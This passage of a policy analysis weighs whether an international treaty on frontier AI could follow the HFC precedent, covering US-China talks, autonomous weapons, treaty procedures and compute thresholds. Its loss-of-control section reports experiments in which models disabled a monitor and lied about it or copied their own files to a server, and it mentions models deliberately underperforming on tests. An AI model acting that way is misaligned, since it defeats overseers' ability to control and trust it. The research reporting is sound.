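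The accord at first had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its goals (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Standards for controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

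The reported commitments concern companies' internal procedures, and none restricts what a company may train or release. Each company hires its own auditor, and no foreign government is involved. A treaty with the same requirements would be a small concession for the United States, but a stricter one would go beyond what the administration has been willing to ask of its own companies.

Domestic rules can make a treaty easier to accept. Congress ordered an American phase-down of HFCs in December 2020, and when the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment less than two years later, American law already required most of what the amendment did. The accord could do the same for an AI treaty if Congress turned it into law, and its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Its supporters disagree about whether that is the plan. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas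 David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026 by late November, and AI was on the agenda at the last two meetings. Before the September summit in Washington, Trump said he didn't expect it to produce guardrails. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said of the technology, adding that China's position was the same, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the summit, however, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

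The summit did produce an agreement between the two governments to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, which some observers compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later these questions were still unsettled, and public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

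American policy then seemed to move both toward and away from cooperation with China on AI. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet the meeting ended with an agreement on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

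In the clearest account of the guardrails, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent added that the new agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why both sides could accept it. Neither government wants a machine to start a war, and the word "major" leaves plenty of room for autonomous drones. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

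So far the two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other, and to avoid something neither wanted to do. These steps are useful, especially in a crisis, but they do not limit either country's capabilities. Trump reportedly objects to global regulation, so a treaty body with more than a hundred members is an unattractive place for him to agree to more.

China's willingness is harder to judge. Xi has repeatedly asked for safety cooperation, but a government can call for limits without having to accept them itself if its rival is sure to refuse. Nobody has yet offered China a binding limit on its own developers, so there is no evidence of how it would respond. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

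### Autonomous weapons, an AI issue inside an existing treaty

Governments have already tried to bring one AI issue, autonomous weapons, under an existing treaty. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It consists of a short general agreement and a set of protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as landmines or incendiary bombs. Members can add protocols on other kinds. This gave governments a much stronger legal basis than they had for HFCs, because nobody had to argue that the treaty's existing wording covered the new issue.

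The members also used this power successfully in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them in battle. Few armies had plans that depended on such weapons, so the members gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

The members took up autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human involvement, in 2013. A formal group of government experts began meeting in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, but the members adopted no binding rules. Supporters of a treaty hoped for progress at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres, the Pope and the Red Cross also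 wanted binding rules.

About 100 countries supported binding rules for "killer robots" on a short timetable, as Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. After five days of talks, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president, Julien Thoni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The members left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

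The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement". *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws, who found it "disappointing but could have been much worse". All three descriptions are fair. After thirteen years, the members have a deadline and a task for the first time, but opponents of new laws have given up nothing.

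China is not among the opponents in these reports, but its earlier support for a ban was limited. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, and it defined such weapons so narrowly that few real systems would have qualified.

The case is a fairly clean test of conditions 3 and 5 because the convention did well on several others. It already regulated the same armies and the same kind of activity, its text allowed the addition, and a large majority of members agreed that there was a problem. But a few military powers expected to lose by restraint, and neither the good legal fit nor thirteen years of expert meetings won their consent.

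Governments' response to proposed limits on autonomous weapons is only partial evidence of how they would respond to limits on frontier AI. Many autonomous weapons run on specialised software that has little to do with the most capable models, and a treaty could require safety tests on commercial models without covering weapons, which would be easier for governments to accept. But limits on frontier AI would affect both armies and some of the world's most valuable companies, so they would probably meet more resistance than limits on weapons alone.

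### How high stakes change a consensus vote

Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes if nobody formally objects. States do not have to like it. Leaving out a great deal, a government will let a proposal through when

benefit + payment + price of blocking ≥ cost

A government would accept treaty limits on frontier AI if what it gains from them, including limits on its rivals, plus any compensation and the avoided annoyance of other governments and embarrassment of being the one to refuse, outweighs what it gives up. Adoption requires this to hold for every member, so the outcome depends on the member with the most to lose, however keen the others are.

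When a treaty limit would harm a government's interests only slightly, the blame for blocking it is often enough to make the government accept. Governments with mild objections stay silent, which is how consensus bodies get most of their work done. The Kigali limits required a larger sacrifice, but delays and payments could still outweigh it. Limits on frontier AI would require such a large sacrifice from the leading states that payments would barely offset it, and a few days of bad publicity would matter even less. Blame is also a weaker deterrent when several powers object, because they share it.

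When the stakes are high, negotiators who expect a veto also remove whatever would provoke it before anyone votes. ABC News made this point about Geneva, where any deal was likely to rest on "a low common denominator". Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" is a small example.

A different voting rule would solve only part of the problem. The ozone treaties allow a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment to the Montreal Protocol if efforts at consensus fail. If the roughly 100 supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons were all members of the convention, they would make up about 78 per cent of it, enough to adopt those rules by a two-thirds vote. But an amendment or protocol binds only the states that accept it, so the rules would not have bound the United States, Russia or Israel.

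A state can belong to the convention without accepting a particular protocol, so the opponents in Geneva could have let the others go ahead and then declined to join. They resisted anyway, presumably because a protocol adopted in the convention's name would still put pressure on them and help define acceptable conduct. Diplomats should expect the same over frontier AI, where the leading states may object to rules that would not legally bind them.

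| Proposal | 3. Affordable restraint | 5. Willing key states |
|---|---|---|
| HFC limits, 2016 | Met | Met |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | Not met | Not met |
| Limits on training, releasing or using frontier AI | Not met | Not met |
| Audits and incident reports for frontier AI | Met | Partly met |

The last condition, willing states, depends on whether governments keep the obligations light. Six leading companies have accepted audits, and the United States and China have agreed to an incident channel and an exchange of testing methods. The condition is only partly met because neither government has offered to put these arrangements under a treaty, and Trump has spoken against global regulation.

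The inequality also shows how the scores for limits might change, because large stakes raise the benefit of limits as well as the cost. A government that believed an uncontrolled AI system could do it grave harm would value limits on its rivals very highly, and might accept limits on itself to get them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted mutual limits on nuclear missiles in 1972, despite very high military stakes. But they already agreed on what a nuclear war would do, while governments do not yet agree about the gravest risks from AI.

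## Can treaty procedures keep pace with AI and its disputed risks?

Governments took seven years to bring HFCs under the ozone treaty. The gases, such as HFC-134a, trapped as much heat in 2016 as in 2009, and hardly anyone at the talks disputed their warming effect. Frontier AI, by contrast, would change during the talks, which is the problem of manageable pace (condition 6), and negotiators would start out disagreeing about what they were trying to prevent, which is the problem of agreed harm (condition 4).

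### The Kigali calendar beside AI progress

CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, across 1,507 tasks. The best score rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty scientists set up by the UN General Assembly. The formal talks on the Kigali Amendment alone also took about a year.

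| Span | The Kigali Amendment | AI over a similar span |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Formal negotiation, up to October 2016 | The best CyberGym score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% |
| 13 months | From adoption to the twentieth ratification | The software tasks that leading systems could finish became 3.6 to 9.5 times longer, at a doubling every four to seven months |
| 6 years | From adoption to American ratification | Weekly users of conversational AI went from almost none to more than a billion |
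| 7 years | From the first proposal to adoption | The software tasks that models could finish about half the time grew from seconds of human work to a working day or more |

The user figure and the doubling time also come from the panel. HFC use was growing by 10–15 per cent a year when governments took up the issue, so it was doubling every five to seven years.

A rule written in October 2025 would already have gaps. Bengio and colleagues found that agents then reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, so negotiators could reasonably have assumed that a person would check nearly everything agents produced, and made human review a requirement. Nine months later, the panel concluded that institutions designed around a human in the loop do not fit agents that act on their own, and that adding a reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the result. A rule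 that applied when a company released a model to the public would have missed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A limit on training computation would also have missed some of the progress, since gains have come increasingly from work done after the main training run.

The gaps would be much larger over seven years. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Diplomats who began work on a treaty that month would probably have focused on fake news.

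Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for AI progress in 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and consider a plateau plausible if data or energy runs short. But AI now writes much of the code for new AI, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. Negotiators would need a rule they can change quickly, so that it works in either case.

### Treaty procedures that are faster than an amendment

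Several treaties let their members change some provisions without the separate ratifications that make amendments slow, and they do it in different ways.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can use a procedure called adjustment to tighten controls on chemicals the treaty already lists. The protocol's expert panels assess the evidence, and a member proposes new figures or dates. The secretariat sends the proposal to every member at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If members cannot reach consensus, they can pass the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it, six months after the formal notification. In September 2007, members used an adjustment to bring forward the end of HCFC use in developing countries by ten years, and it took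 effect the following May.

International law rarely binds a state that has voted no. Governments tolerate this exception in the Montreal Protocol because an adjustment can change only the numbers for chemicals they have already agreed to control. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, so HFCs could not be added by adjustment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for changing its annexes, including the lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. A member sends its proposal to the head of the treaty's organisation, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council is in favour and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. If any member objects, the full conference decides. Members first changed the lists after attackers used a Novichok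 nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. In November 2019 the conference agreed to add the Novichok family, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

The third procedure is tacit acceptance, under which a change binds states unless enough of them object. The best-known example is the convention on the safety of life at sea, which governments run through the International Maritime Organization. Under the convention's 1960 version, two-thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment explicitly, and not one of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever reached that number. The 1974 version reversed the burden:

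1. The organisation circulates a proposal at least six months before its safety committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt it.
3. Governments then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone who has not objected.

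After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure for a security code for ships and ports. They adopted it in December 2002, and it was in force by July 2004.

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and a treaty update takes *T* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before the new rule applies. The table sets *T* to the shortest time each procedure allows and *d* to the panel's range of four to seven months.

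| Procedure | Shortest time | Growth in task length meanwhile | AI rules it could update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | 12 months | 3 to 8 times | Numbers and dates, such as how often auditors must visit or the test score at which a model needs outside review |
| Annex change (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 14 months | 4 to 11 times | Lists, such as the dangerous abilities companies must test for and the tests they must use |
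| Tacit acceptance (safety of life at sea) | 24 months | 11 to 64 times | Technical standards, such as security for stored model files, the form of incident reports or the qualifications of auditors |

Technical standards would stay useful longest, since a good way of protecting a file from thieves remains useful when the file contains a better model. Lists of tests would go out of date fastest, and fourteen months is a long time to keep using the same ones. The panel describes tests that models now pass almost perfectly, tests whose answers they have memorised, and models that may recognise when they are being tested.

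The fast procedures also depend on slow ones, because they apply only to subjects the treaty already covers. Members would first have to add AI through an amendment or a new protocol. Even then, the fast procedures could not introduce a different kind of rule. Members could adjust the score at which a model needs review, but if the danger moved from single models to teams of agents, they would probably need another amendment or protocol.

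The other weakness is that states can object. The tonnage rule protects the states with the most ships, and the leading AI powers would surely want something similar. If an AI treaty counted computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could block any update alone, because it has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, by the panel's figures. Without such a rule, it could still opt out. In July 2025 it rejected the latest changes to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which also treat silence as consent.

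The members would need up-to-date science as well. Ozone experts prepare their assessments at least every four years. For AI, even a year has proved too long, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* when they published an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report* in October 2025. The UN's timetable is no quicker. Its scientific panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped to create the panel, said that governments could review its mandate only in 2027 or 2028, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

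Condition 6 is therefore not met for limits defined by what models can do. It is partly met for audits, incident reports and security standards. These change more slowly, and tacit acceptance could keep them roughly current.

### What the scientific assessments agree on

The UN panel and the team behind the *International AI Safety Report* now do for AI something like what the expert panels do for ozone. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the *Safety Report* and co-chairs the panel, two of the report's senior advisers also sit on the panel, and the panel cites the report for several of its main points.

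| Risk | Both assessments accept | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals already use AI in attacks, and models find flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI gives non-experts more help than before | How far other obstacles still stop them |
| Manipulation | AI-written messages change people's minds in experiments | How much this has mattered outside the laboratory |
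| Loss of control | Models have deceived people and evaded oversight in experiments, and nobody can reliably rule out worse | Whether future systems will have the ability and the tendency, and how likely a disaster is |
| Military destabilisation | Nothing: neither covers it | Everything |

The evidence on cyberattacks is the strongest. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The panel adds that a model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reports that developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before, though this figure counts repairs, not attacks. Both groups accept that the same skill helps attackers and defenders, but neither can yet tell which side it helps more.

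The two sources differ in emphasis on manipulation. Bengio and colleagues consider the real-world use of AI for manipulation documented but not yet widespread, while the panel writes of elections "heavily influenced" by AI-generated deepfakes but concedes that experts contest some of its examples. Their views on biological misuse are close, and the panel lists the size of that risk among the questions it cannot answer with confidence.

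Loss of control is harder to assess because it has not happened. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would require a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Researchers have seen partial forms of the first two. In one experiment, a model instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what it had done. In another, a model copied what it took to be its own files to a new server. Such behaviour was usually crude and easy to catch, which is partly why Bengio and colleagues did not think the systems of late 2025 could escape control.

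The panel was blunter seven months later. It found that oversight mechanisms could not adequately manage the risk of losing control of AI agents, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions was accumulating. Some of the difference may be a matter of tone, but some reflects new evidence. At the *Safety Report*'s launch in February, Bengio told Transformer for *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year."

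The resolution that created the panel confines it to non-military matters, so it does not cover military AI. The panel reads this limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

Governments may disagree even where scientists agree. The panel's members include two scientists each from the United States and China and one from Russia, but all of them serve as individuals. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the governments that nominated advisers to the *Safety Report*. The United States, the most important state for any treaty, has thus kept its distance from both assessments.

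### How experts divide over extinction

Experts disagree most about the worst case. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite think AI could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others think this implausible, either because AI will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both groups mostly know the same experiments, but one sees early versions of a dangerous ability that is improving fast, while the other sees contrived situations in which researchers came close to asking for the bad behaviour. More experiments of the same kind are unlikely to settle the argument.

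The dispute became a public quarrel in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, claimed that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July said it might already be too late to prevent this. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported that several members of the UN panel objected to such language. Joelle Barral, who is also an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, complained that people treat AI risk either as the end of everything or as nothing at all. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

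None of the three said that the risk was imaginary, but a 2026 headline in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, says that UN experts had refuted AI "doomsday theory". The same article quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who put the chance of doomsday in 2030 at 0 per cent. Huang sells hardware that an AI slowdown would make less valuable, and Barral works for a leading developer. Coxon gave up a job at one, so he had less to gain from his warning. But sincerity is not evidence about the risk, because a sincere person can still overestimate or underestimate it.

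The HFC negotiators had much firmer estimates to work with than exist for AI, where estimates of the probability of the worst outcome range from zero to near certainty. Chemists can measure how much infrared radiation a gas absorbs and estimate how long it stays in the air, then use both to calculate the warming effect of a tonne. The treaty gives HFC-134a a value of 1,430 relative to carbon dioxide. The UN's climate science panel revised that figure to 1,300 in 2013 and to about 1,530 in 2021, so the best estimate stayed within a tenth of the treaty's value for more than a decade.

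The HFC figure also gave negotiators a unit they could use to write a cap in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, trade one gas against another and work out what each country's timetable would achieve. AI has no accepted unit of danger, so a limit has to use a stand-in such as a test score. But unlike a gas, a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Much of the scientific case for AI limits also rests on a lack of assurance that AI is safe. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a statement by Bengio that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a serious reason for caution, and regulators of aircraft and medicines routinely put the burden of proof on the maker. But the HFC negotiators never had to settle who carried that burden, and a government that disliked the cost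 of AI limits could say that nobody had shown any damage.

Condition 4 is partly met. Governments could agree now on a common account of AI's role in cyberattacks. In September, more than twenty governments and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding oversight of frontier models. But governments have no common account of loss of control, the risk that would justify the strictest limits.

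### Would early, light commitments answer the disagreement?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that disagreement is a reason to start early with modest duties and tighten them as evidence arrives. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised a version of this idea at the UN in September 2026. He suggested considering a framework convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves detailed obligations for later. He thought it was "too late to call for a halt", given superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

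The ozone regime is the best precedent. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required its parties to do little more than conduct research and exchange information. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and in 1990 its parties decided to phase them out completely. The protocol had included an adjustment procedure from the start, so the parties could tighten their duties without negotiating a new treaty.

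The 1992 climate convention, like the ozone convention, began with light commitments, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. The ozone parties soon had clear evidence of a hole in the ozone layer and substitutes for CFCs that a few large companies were ready to sell, whereas fossil fuels were used in every part of the economy. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels than like CFCs in how affordable restraint would be.

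The speed of AI progress also weakens the reply. The thirty months between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol were quick for diplomacy, but at the slower of the panel's two rates, the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish would grow about twentyfold in that time. Acting early also risks entrenching outdated tests, which is one half of the evidence dilemma, because the first tests that governments write down may be obsolete within a year.

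Light commitments would still be worthwhile if they produced the missing evidence. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that international action might be achievable on detecting and sharing information about AI incidents. A duty to report incidents would place little burden on developers, and the case for it would not depend on which side was right about extinction. Governments could learn from the reports whether behaviour seen in laboratories was also occurring in ordinary use. An expiry date would reduce the danger of entrenchment, because members would have to renew the duty and could drop whatever had failed.

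| Proposal | 4. Agreed harm | 6. Manageable pace |
|---|---|---|
| HFC limits, 2016 | Met | Met |
| Limits on training, releasing or using frontier AI | Partly met | Not met |
| Audits and incident reports for frontier AI | Met | Partly met |

Audits and incident reports are rated "met" on agreed harm because they require much less agreement. A government only has to accept that the systems can fail or help criminals, which both assessments treat as established.

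Negotiators could also agree in advance on what would trigger stricter limits. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and some of these set out what the developer will do if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. States could make similar commitments in a treaty, so that a sceptical government would accept a limit it never expected to face, and a worried one would have a guarantee if it proved right. But someone would have to establish that the trigger had been met. If the trigger were a test score, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, or the model might do so on its own. An incident that outsiders could confirm, such as an AI system breaking into another company's network without instructions, would be much harder to hide or dispute, but some damage would already have been done.

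## What could a treaty count when chips are concentrated but algorithms spread?

Most treaties with working controls limit something that inspectors can weigh or count. The Montreal Protocol caps gases by the tonne. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by weight and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals and must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain common industrial chemicals.

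Such numbers work when the danger rises with the amount and the material is hard enough to make that only a limited number of plants produce it. Two tonnes of HFC-134a warm the planet twice as much as one, and few factories make it. But a small sample of microbes can grow into a large stock within days. The 1972 ban on biological weapons therefore prohibits agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than setting a limit in kilograms, and it has never had inspectors.

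Like plutonium, AI chips are scarce and expensive. Trained models and training methods spread more like microbes, since a model is a file that can be copied and researchers carry the methods from one company to the next. How well existing treaty instruments would work on AI (condition 2) depends on how much of the risk stays tied to the chips.

### Who makes the chips

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips that very few firms can make. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the supply chain. The five largest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips for all of them except Huawei. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive part of the chip. TSMC then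 combines processor and memory in a single package. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Many of its steps have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Demand is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, concludes that a system of checks would need the consent of fewer players because of this concentration.

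Huawei is the main exception. American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it relies increasingly on a separate Chinese supply chain that works without ASML's most advanced machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million, but Huawei's chips are weaker and will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Memory is the bottleneck, and if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips will probably trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Records from TSMC and the three memory makers would therefore cover the great majority of new AI computing power for the rest of the decade, and China's government would have to report the remainder.

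Inspectors would need to count computing power instead of chips, since one new chip does the work of many old ones. Epoch converts each type into "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip released in 2022, much as the Kigali negotiators converted each gas into its carbon dioxide equivalent. The conversion is cruder for chips because it uses a chip's rated speed and leaves out memory and software, which can greatly affect actual performance.

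Starting a count late matters less for chips than for plutonium, which lasts thousands of years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that continued, after one year a register of new chips alone would cover 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold, and after three years it would cover 94 per cent.

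A list of chip owners would still not show who was building which AI systems. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world total, which means much of the listed hardware would be used for other work.

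### How much compute a frontier model needs

Most proposals for limits apply to training, which developers measure in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some 2026 models have probably passed 10^27, but the evidence is thin. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for one of them.

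President Biden's now defunct executive order required companies to report runs at the level of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on paper. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of that size would occupy some 29,000 chips for 100 days. At the 2022 price of $34,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 billion.

But this is no longer much for a leading developer. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so the run would take up less than 2 per cent of its capacity. The estimate ranges from 1.25 to 2.2 million, but the run's share would be small anywhere in that range. Chip records would therefore show who is able to train a frontier model, but inspectors would need to look inside a company's data centres to learn whether it was doing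 so.

More compute also doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because xAI had not improved its methods as much as its rivals had.

### What escapes the count

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can count the copies. Since January 2026, open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's combined index of abilities, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

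The gap is somewhat wider in hacking. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured it at four to seven months with a model released in June 2026, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

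Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. All these lags are measured against released closed models. The lag behind companies' strongest internal models is presumably longer, but outsiders can't measure it.

The gap is probably short partly because developers can train a small "student" model to imitate a large, stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Strictly speaking, distillation uses the teacher's internal scores for each possible next word, which outsiders rarely see, but they can often pay for the teacher's written answers and train on those.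 Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text its developers generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A rule that counts only the student's training run leaves out the compute that produced much of the student's ability.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o, had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to work on each answer. It scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of the original run. After release, customers can connect a model to other software or run thousands of copies at once, and a total of training compute includes neither.

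A count of chips would capture some of this use after training, since running many copies of a model takes hardware. OpenAI already uses about half of its computing power to serve users. Chip records therefore remain more useful than training thresholds as more of the computing happens after training.

### A threshold that has to keep falling

Suppose governments agreed today that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations needed outside review. As methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. To keep catching that ability after *t* years, governments would have to lower the threshold to

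10^26 / *g*^*t*

where *g* is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after seven years, the time it took to negotiate the Kigali Amendment, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 3^7, or 2,187. The threshold would have to be about 4.6 × 10^22.

The same ability would take 13 H100s running for 100 days, down from 29,000. Chip performance per dollar has also doubled roughly every two and a half years. If both trends held, chips worth about $65,000 would do in year seven what takes $1 billion worth today. Export officials can watch for billion-dollar orders, but a $65,000 order would be hard to tell apart from the equipment purchases of thousands of ordinary businesses.

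The threefold rate comes from research on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, based on the falling price of using models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, put many tests on a single scale, and its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

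The best recent estimate of algorithmic progress is well above threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, puts the rate at about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included. Its 80 per cent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and its author acknowledges that the guess could easily change.

| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
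|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of the range) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 times (older estimates) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
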